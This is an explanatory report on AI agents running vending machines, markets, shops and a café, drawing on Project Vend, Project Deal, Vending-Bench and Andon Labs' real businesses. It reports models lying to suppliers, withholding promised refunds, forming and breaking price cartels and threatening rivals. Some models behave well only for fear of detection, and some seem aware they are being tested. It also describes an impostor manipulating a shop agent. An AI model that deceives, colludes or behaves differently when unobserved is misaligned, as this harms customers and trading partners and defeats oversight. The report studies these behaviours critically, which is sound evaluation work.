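The review of earlier research in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise treats sycophancy from human-feedback training as a possible cause of early concessions, separate from faulty reasoning. But models can compromise too readily without that training, as did the network that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 only to imitate human bargainers. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), imitation training raised the rate at which a small language model conceded too much to 29.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning made its concessions more selective.

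The newsroom's fake board minutes exploited a different weakness. A shopkeeper should stop selling if its board orders it to, so the agents' mistake was believing the order was real. At one of Andon Labs' machines, someone copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only people's names, so it couldn't tell the impostor from the employee. A shopkeeper trained to be hard-nosed would have had the same problem. A person had to approve the final purchase, and no order went through.

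This evidence suggests that inadequate tools caused the bad prices and that training to be helpful caused most of the discounts and gifts. A stronger test would have a model run the same shop, with the same tools and customers, before and after that training, but nobody has published one. As a longer-term remedy, Anthropic proposed reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions. Training with money as the reward can produce a firmer bargainer, such as the buyer that Liu and colleagues tested against a begging seller, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training one side this way also lowered its honesty ratings.

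Newer models have removed much of the problem without special training for the shop. By June 2026, Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that Claudius was quoting fewer prices that were too low and needed less restraint from Cash. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that Petersson said the office machine was doing so well within six months that it had become "a bit boring". Petersson's company sells this kind of expertise, and he gave no figures.

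Fortune's staff also tested a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. They sent it a forged letter on hotel stationery, and it refused. This is weak evidence of scepticism, since the letter seems to have supported requests for things like firearms, and even the first Claudius had refused sensitive orders. Vendo did badly with dozens of requests at once, apparently because of problems with memory and workload. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

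### A market with an agent for everyone

In the shop, Claude's generosity cost the operator money and benefited the customers. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude work for the customers instead. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in San Francisco. Nobody trained the agents for this or told them all to make as much money as possible. Each agent followed its owner's wishes, and Anthropic later used prices to measure how well the agents had done.

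Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents then took turns in random order on Slack, where they could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They never checked back with the people they represented. At the end of the experiment, people brought in the goods and exchanged them, and Anthropic gave each person a gift card for their original budget plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent.

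Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants could watch one run of each kind but did not know which run was real or how they differed. The real run was an all-Opus one, so the deals in which Haiku did badly were simulated and nobody lost money on them.

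In the real run, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They haggled in ordinary English without a fixed format. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it kept this up throughout. Another told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

Because the agents did not check back with their owners, at least one made an odd purchase, buying its owner the same snowboard he already had. It had inferred his tastes well but had no information about what he owned, and one question to him would have prevented the mistake. Even so, 46 per cent of the participants who answered said they would pay for a service like this.

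### What the weaker model cost its owner

The mixed runs let Anthropic compare how the same person did with each model. In one run, an Opus agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

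| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 higher | 0.378 |

*The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.*

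The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a difference of $2.50 is a sizeable share of a typical deal. In the real run, the average person took part in about 5.4 deals as a buyer or seller. With a weaker agent, that person would have been around $14 worse off, at $2.50 a deal, and would have missed a couple of trades.

Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. These averages cover different sets of items, so the $5.55 gap may not be entirely due to bargaining. The table's estimates compare prices for the same item, which is fairer, but still include only items that sold. Anthropic notes that if Opus was also better at finding promising deals, these estimates may overstate its advantage.

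Much of the price difference in the ruby sale came from the opening prices, because Haiku started $20 lower. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that opening offers heavily influenced their models' final agreements. An owner could easily correct this mistake by telling the agent what similar items have sold for.

Telling an agent to be tough did not clearly help. Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly to colleagues. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained nearly all of the difference. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Participants chose their own instructions, so these comparisons are less reliable than those between randomly assigned models. But Seymour Cash, despite its strict instructions, also gave way to Claudius.

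### Whether owners noticed

After the market closed, participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could be due to chance.

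Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage may be too strong. With only 28 people, the test could easily miss a moderate preference for Opus, and the split leans that way. The fairness ratings are more convincing, although a price can be fair and still be lower than a better agent would have got. The owner of the ruby might think $35 reasonable until they learn that somebody would have paid $65.

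Participants at least saw the results of all four runs before they answered the survey. In an ordinary market, the ruby's owner would see only the $35. A shopkeeper can find out that its agent is losing money by comparing revenue with costs, as Anthropic did with Claudius. A private seller has no such record, so a cheap agent that closes deals politely could undersell for years without the seller noticing.

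Owners also can't fix this just by looking for the strongest model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in simulated supply-chain negotiations and found that the split of the gains depended on which models met. A model's share against a copy of itself did not predict its share against a rival. The different pairings lost only 1.25 to 4.88 percentage points of the total available gain, so unequal agents mostly shifted money from one side to the other.

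### Selling to the customer and working for the customer

Anthropic and Andon Labs worried about discounts in Project Vend because they saved customers money at the shop's expense. In Project Deal, the same generosity would cost the customer the agent represented. If both agents concede equally readily, neither side necessarily gains much, but if one is firmer, the other's owner loses money to a stranger. Making an agent less agreeable therefore helps customers if it bargains for them, but hurts them if it represents the shop they are buying from.

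The two projects also differed in whom the agents talked to. Claudius talked to customers all day, while the people whose money it was spending were mostly silent. Its instructions described it as the machine's owner, so they did not identify anyone who would lose out when it gave things away. In Project Deal, each agent represented a named person, but that person was absent and it bargained with another agent.

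*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents from eight language models across seven bargaining games, with and without their user in the conversation. On average, agents got better results when their user was present. The gain was large in games that were mainly about dividing money or settling a price, and close to zero in *Deal or No Deal*, the game with books, hats and balls. The gain was also much larger for Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, than for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

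A model trained as an assistant may tend to favour whoever is talking to it, which is one possible explanation for both these results and Andon Labs' experience. Customers benefited from this at the office shop, and reminders from Andon Labs staff led the agent to pursue profit again. If that is right, the participants with Haiku agents might have got better prices by staying in the conversation, although they would then have lost much of the convenience of having an agent.

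## Vending-Bench: a simulated year scored by bank balance

Vending-Bench is Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. Every model starts with the same machine and $500, so Andon Labs can repeat the test with different models, which Anthropic could not do with a month in its office shop. Software plays the customers and suppliers, and no real money changes hands. Andon Labs tells each model to make as much money as it can in a simulated year, then ranks the models by their final bank balances. The models are not trained on these runs.

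### Running the machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, the machine stands on a street in San Francisco, and the location costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year. A model that sold nothing would use up its $500 after 250 days. If it then failed to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run would end early.

The model searches the internet for wholesalers, agrees on prices with them by email and pays for the goods, which arrive at a storeroom. It then stocks the vending machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. It also has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders. The simulation calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

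After its experience with real vending machines, Andon Labs designed the suppliers to be difficult. Honest suppliers bargain hard, and others quote absurd prices or deliver something different from what they agreed to. Deliveries can arrive late, and a reliable supplier can go out of business. Customers email to demand refunds, and the model decides whether to pay them.

The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year. Unsold stock adds nothing to it, so a model does better if it stops reordering in time to sell what it has.

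The prompt gives the model the role of Charles Paxton, an AI agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff, and says Andon Labs will judge it "solely on your bank account balance". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter instruction, to do "whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". It calls this the model's single instruction, but the published prompt also covers addresses, fees and payments. Both wordings leave the model to decide which ways of making money are acceptable.

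In the first version of Vending-Bench, from early 2025, the main problem was keeping a model on task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once decided to close the business, but the program kept charging the $2 daily fee, and the model reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. The FBI was not part of the simulation, so no reply came, and the model sent increasingly urgent messages in capital letters. The company's founders told Latent Space that by mid-2026 models survived the full year every time.

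### Balances in September 2026

The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with the three newer results in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
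| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | ± $787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |

*Each average covers five or six runs in which the model had no competitors.*

With so few runs, many places in this ranking could easily change. Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but its results varied by about $2,000 between runs. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is much less likely to be due to luck.

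Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, and Grok 4.7 made about 300 times as much. But Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5.

The balances also exclude the cost of running the model. A simulated year with Astra costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the business had to pay those fees, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

### A refund of $3.50

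In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, beating the previous best of $5,478, set by Gemini 3 Pro. The founders told Latent Space that they used to ask an AI coding assistant to search each model's records for anything worth posting online, and it rarely found much. In Opus 4.6's records, it found that the model had lied, taken part in price cartels and exploited a rival in trouble.

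Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund to Bonnie, a simulated customer who had complained about an expired Snickers bar. *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk (Petersson, 2026), showed the model's subsequent reasoning. The model considered telling her that the payment was on its way, but rejected this as dishonest. It then considered ignoring her, but decided that paying would take less time than answering more emails. Finally, it decided to skip the refund because "every dollar matters", and Bonnie never got her money. According to Claude World, the model's review of the year listed refund avoidance as a successful strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars.

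Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It got a 40 per cent discount from one by claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it had been buying from competitors too. It also claimed that other suppliers had quoted 50 to 80 cents for chips, a figure that appeared nowhere in the simulation. The caddy seller told similar lies about its own lowest price, but it had been trained with profit as its reward, whereas Opus 4.6 had only been instructed to make money.

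The cartel formed in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location. They share suppliers, can see each other's stock, and can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own balance. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, which pushes prices down. Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

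When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 per cent. Charging a desperate competitor more is ordinary business, and GPT-5.2 could have refused. Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones to itself, which is harder to excuse.

Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, nevertheless calls Opus 4.6 well aligned, with about as little misaligned behaviour overall as Opus 4.5. Both findings can be true, because the average across many kinds of test can stay low while behaviour in one kind gets worse.

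### Blaming the prompt

One objection is that Andon Labs' instructions invited this behavior. A model told to do whatever it takes, and scored only on money, might reasonably conclude that it is playing a game where bluffing is accepted, as in Diplomacy, where players lie to each other and nobody doubts their honesty afterwards.

The prompt's wording matters. The founders told Latent Space that they had tried other prompts. The misconduct stopped when they told models that the score depended only on ethics, and the models became more aggressive when told to be aggressive and put profit first. Prompts between these extremes produced intermediate behavior.

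Petersson replies that many real operators will write aggressive prompts, and he is not convinced that a model should deceive people just because its operator wants results. Firms often tell human managers to maximise profit, and most managers understand that this doesn't include fixing prices with competitors. Bonnie also had not agreed to be lied to, whereas Diplomacy players have.

The prompt also can't explain why models given the same prompt behaved so differently. In April 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena together. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and Opus 4.7 paid none while GPT-5.5 paid all. Opus 4.7 also invented quotes when it haggled with suppliers, whereas GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 still earned more, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the result on X, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5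 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 took part in some price cartels. When each model ran a machine alone, GPT-5.5 finished with $7,524 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Refunds probably explain only part of that gap, since 300 refunds of $3.50 each would cost $1,050, less than a third of the difference.

The founders told Latent Space that misconduct had persisted in every Claude model they had tested since Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, made a rival dependent on it for supplies, dictated its prices and threatened to cut it off. The founders said recent OpenAI and Gemini models almost never behaved this way, but admitted that OpenAI's models might be better at hiding misconduct. Much of the evidence that Claude planned to lie came from reading its reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't fully show its own models' reasoning to outsiders.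 Cartels are easier to detect because the models have to email each other to form one.

### Opus 4.8 and the fear of getting caught

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned much less. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026), Andon Labs reported no lies about refunds and no attempts to control a rival's supplies. The model still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

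Opus 4.8 probably earned less because of poor business decisions, not because it was more honest. It sent about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership", more than Opus 4.6's average year-end balance. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales had stopped, citing "premium positioning".

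Some of these problems came from too much reasoning. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as it did one setting lower. This filled its working memory faster, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost important information as a result. It did much better at the lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

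Petersson points to another cause. He says Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to teach business skills. Dropping it could have made the model both a worse negotiator and less ruthless, without either change causing the other. The disclosure also means that money, or something close to it, may have shaped the earlier Claude models during training, even though Vending-Bench itself uses money only as an instruction and a score.

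The model's reasoning also raised doubts about its better conduct. Before agreeing to one cartel, it considered whether rivals might report "this 'collusion'", since the Arena includes a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It concluded that the rules allowed collusion, agreed, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. Another time, it turned down a cartel because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules".

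Andon Labs concluded that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to fear the consequences rather than object to the act. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given a different reason for refusing to collude: "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." In a real business, a model that behaves well only to avoid punishment might misbehave once it concluded that nobody was checking.

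A few quotations can't establish what caused the behaviour. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its decision, and reasoning that mentions rules may omit ethical objections that also played a part. A better test would be to remove the reporting tool from some games and check whether the same model colludes more in them.

Opus 4.8 also threatened rivals who broke a price agreement, warning that one of them "would bleed out first" in a price war. In his later talk, Petersson listed such threats as power-seeking. By that standard, the model behaved slightly worse than the May results suggested.

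### When the model knows the customers aren't real

Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June, returned to the older behavior. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it proposed every price cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 now always refused them. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With only 24 runs, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

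According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. That explains only part of the difference, because Fable 5 also devoted more than twice as large a share of those emails to coordination.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement anyway, because the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

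It also recognized, at least some of the time, that the business was simulated. It reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.6 had already written about "in-game time". Researchers call a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and it makes the results of any simulation hard to interpret. Refusing a refund to a simulated customer harms nobody, and a model that recognized this might treat real customers well.

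The founders tested part of this idea by telling models that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody. The models behaved even worse. This supports the view that models hold back less when they believe nobody will be harmed, so they might hold back more in a real shop. But when Opus 4.8 suspected it was in a simulation, it sometimes wondered what punishments the simulation might contain, which made it more careful. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore behave worse or better than it would in a real business.

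The founders compared the problem with violent video games. Nobody worries when a person kills a character in *Grand Theft Auto*, because people can tell the game from real life. Petersson told Latent Space that he would not bet on models making that distinction. His co-founder, Axel Backlund, added that developers train models in many simulations while telling them that the simulations are real. A model that has learned to disbelieve that claim might also mistake a real shop for a test.

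Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had treated everything in the simulation as harmless, it should have had no objection to fraud either. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does the most harm. Alternatively, its training may have included many clear examples of fraud and few of price-fixing by email.

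Andon Labs has started to build tests that look less like tests by copying the whole environment of one of its real businesses, including its accumulated history, and letting the copy continue in simulation. Petersson demonstrated this on stage with a copy of an AI-run store. When he asked the agent whether it was in a simulation, it said it was running a real store. He says that models are much less suspicious in such copies, especially in their first few turns. The model comparison he presented involved a song request at a radio station, so it doesn't show whether a less suspicious Claude would have refunded Bonnie.

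### A price floor at $2.15

In late July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the Arena together. Reece (2026), in a blog post, quotes TechCrunch's account of one episode. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out within a couple of days at a profit. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

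Suppose 300 people a day want a drink, always choose the cheapest machine, and divide evenly when the prices are equal. At the agreed $2.15, each model sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each and makes $65 a day. When Sol drops to $2.14, it gets all 300 customers and makes $192 a day, nearly three times as much, while its rivals make nothing.

This lasts only until the others notice. If they match Sol at $2.14, each model makes $64. If they keep undercutting each other until the price is $1.51, each makes $1. Sol would then make $64 a day less than under the agreement, so two days of price war would wipe out the extra $127 from one day of cheating. Sol gains more from cheating if its rivals are slow to find out. If they took a week to respond, Sol would gain $889 first, and the price war would need about two weeks to cancel that out.

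The promise about selling out reduces Sol's gain from breaking the agreement. If each machine held 200 bottles, Sol would make $130 in two days by keeping the agreement, or $128 in less than a day by breaking it. The advantage of breaking it would depend on how quickly Sol could refill the machine.

Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both rivals' low prices hurt Kimi K3. Without being asked, Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund, though unlike Opus 4.6 it did not promise refunds and then fail to pay them.

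The number of broken agreements measures how far rivals could trust each model, not how much harm it did. A cartel makes customers pay more, so they gain when a member cheats. If all three models had kept to the agreed price of $2.15, no agreement would have been broken, but every buyer would have paid 65 cents above cost. Price cartels are also illegal, as the founders pointed out to Latent Space.

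Anthropic had just reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed attributes the conflict mainly to different methods, since Anthropic used its standard audits and Andon Labs used a competition for money. A model could behave honestly in most conversations and still deceive people when a year's earnings depend on it.

### September: no cartels, but lies to suppliers

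In September, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Each ran the business alone six times, and all three played together in four Arena games. None of them colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time.

However, all three lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The company also accepted hard bargaining as normal, so a model could ask for any price as long as it didn't falsely claim to have paid that price before.

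In one run, Opus 5.5 methodically understated its past costs to a new supplier. It multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and said its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months, though it had used that distributor for only about three weeks. For example, it listed a can of Coke at $0.95 when it had paid about $1.20.

In another run, the model was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The new supplier matched that price, which was 26 per cent less than the model had been paying. The model might have got the same price by offering $1.00 without the lie, because the new supplier was evidently willing to sell at that price.

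Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 whether it could match $2.45, then told someone else that the wholesaler was already selling at $2.45. GPT-6 Sol falsely claimed that its current supplier had quoted it $23.99. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Grok and Opus refused refunds to customers.

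The Claude model had stopped fixing prices, but OpenAI's model had started lying to suppliers. The podcast's summary from a few months earlier, that Claude misbehaves and OpenAI's models don't, is therefore out of date.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and averaged $10,530. Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930, a difference too small to rank them. All three made less than they had alone, as expected when agents compete for the same customers without agreeing on a minimum price.

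### Does misconduct pay?

A model can apparently earn a lot without lying. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515, the most of any model on the leaderboard, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

Cartels are even less necessary, because every balance in the table comes from a model running its machine alone, with no competitors to collude with or betray. Opus 5's record $11,182 matches its solo score on the leaderboard, so broken agreements with rivals cannot have contributed to it, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links the two and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also presents the figure as the result of a competition. In the Arena, where models do compete, Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games and finished behind both of its rivals. A cartel raises prices for all its members, including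 those that didn't organise it, and a model that stays out can undercut them.

Refusing refunds saves money in the simulation because an unhappy customer can't hurt the business afterwards, but cheating customers this way is worth far less than judging which suppliers to trust. Opus 4.6 estimated the savings at hundreds of dollars over a year, while one run of Opus 4.8 lost more than $9,000 on a single scam.

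Lies to suppliers could be worth more than that. A 35-cent discount on each of 5,000 sodas would add $1,750 to the final balance. Andon Labs finds that the most successful models get good prices from suppliers and work steadily through the whole year. They get those prices by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers. A model can do both honestly, for example by citing real quotes from other suppliers instead of inventing them.

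None of this shows how much a particular model gains by misbehaving. Astra and Opus 5.5 differ in many ways besides honesty, and Astra might have made even more if it had lied. To find out, Andon Labs could run the same model with its usual prompt and again with a ban on lying, then compare the balances. The founders have described how such prompt changes affect conduct, but not how they affect earnings.

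## AI-run businesses selling to the public

In Vending-Bench's simulated year, GPT-6 Astra made its $15,515 from computer-generated customers. In 2026 Andon Labs also gave models real money and let them sell to anyone who walked in or clicked on an advertisement. It opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April, and started fifteen small online businesses at the end of November. Most of these customers, unlike the staff who used Anthropic's office shop, had no connection with the people running the experiments.

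In all three trials, the AI agents were told to make a profit, and in the online trial they were also scored on it. None of the trials used revenue as a training signal for a model. At last report, none of the seventeen businesses had made a profit.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 1 April in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was told to open a store and make a profit. The company's launch post, which blooloop quotes, described the instruction more loosely, saying Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it".

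Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, chose the shop's brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop sells books, candles, art prints, games and branded merchandise, and its website offers visitors a free cup of coffee. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and phone. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The website calls Luna the owner, but Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff.

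Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely, and also mentions muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. As the founders expected, the shop had made sales but no profit by mid-August.

The size of the loss is harder to establish. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending at about $13,000 in the first month. By 2 December, when KQED published *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in that piece shows the shop's checkout screen with an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21. If that was the money left from the original $100,000, the shop had used up nearly three quarters of it in eight months. If it was total sales, they averaged a little over $100 a day, too little to pay even one attendant.

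Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The publicity may be worth a good deal to Andon Labs, but that value wouldn't appear in Luna's takings. It also brings in visitors. The shop was on the front page of the New York Times in its first month, so an unknown shop with the same manager would probably sell less.

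### A dismissal that people carried out

In August, Andon Labs announced that an AI boss, Luna, had fired a human employee, the first such firing the company knew of. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It had given warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

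Luna made the recommendation only after its human overseers had raised the question in a way that nearly suggested the answer. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The episode is poor evidence that telling an AI to make a profit makes it a harsh employer. Luna's behavior looks more like that of Claudius in the office shop, which was also lenient with the people it dealt with and forgot its own decisions.

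Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's launch post as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." This arrangement protects the workers, but it also means the trial can't show how far Luna would go to save money on wages.

### A café in Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Baristas made and served the coffee, and Mona gave them instructions over Slack. Mona also arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts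 with wholesalers.

Mona was much worse at ordering stock. Some days it bought too much bread, and other days it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, because Mona no longer had access to old orders once they dropped out of it.

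Forgetting explains Mona's repeated orders, but not all of its odd ones. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026). When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

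By mid-May the café had taken in about $5,700, and its budget had fallen by more than $16,000, to less than $5,000. If the revenue went back into the same account, total spending was nearly $22,000. Landymore concluded that Mona was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Early sales, but not profit, could justify the positive headline. The negative one may also have been premature, because much of the money went on one-time setup costs, according to an Associated Press report carried by AJC (2026). A new café can spend three times its first month's sales and still do well if most of that spending doesn't recur and customers keep coming.

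Customers don't seem to have kept coming to Mona's café. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (12 November) that the café now records fewer than ten purchases on most days. Those purchases would have to average more than $20 each to match sales in the first four weeks, which averaged about $200 a day. On many days, Mona's token costs, the fees for the text the model reads and writes, equal or exceed revenue, leaving nothing for coffee, baristas or rent. Seven months after opening, setup costs can't explain the shortfall.

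### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Luna and Mona mostly resold things other people had made. In the third trial, the models had to come up with something to sell and deliver it themselves, so this trial is the closest case so far to people paying an AI for its own outputs.

Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each one received a US bank account, a debit card, payment processing by Stripe, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start more agents. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

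Andon Labs set four rules:

- The agents could not use cold outreach, meaning messages to people who had not contacted them first.
- Customers had to be able to get refunds easily.
- The product had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- It had to be something the customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

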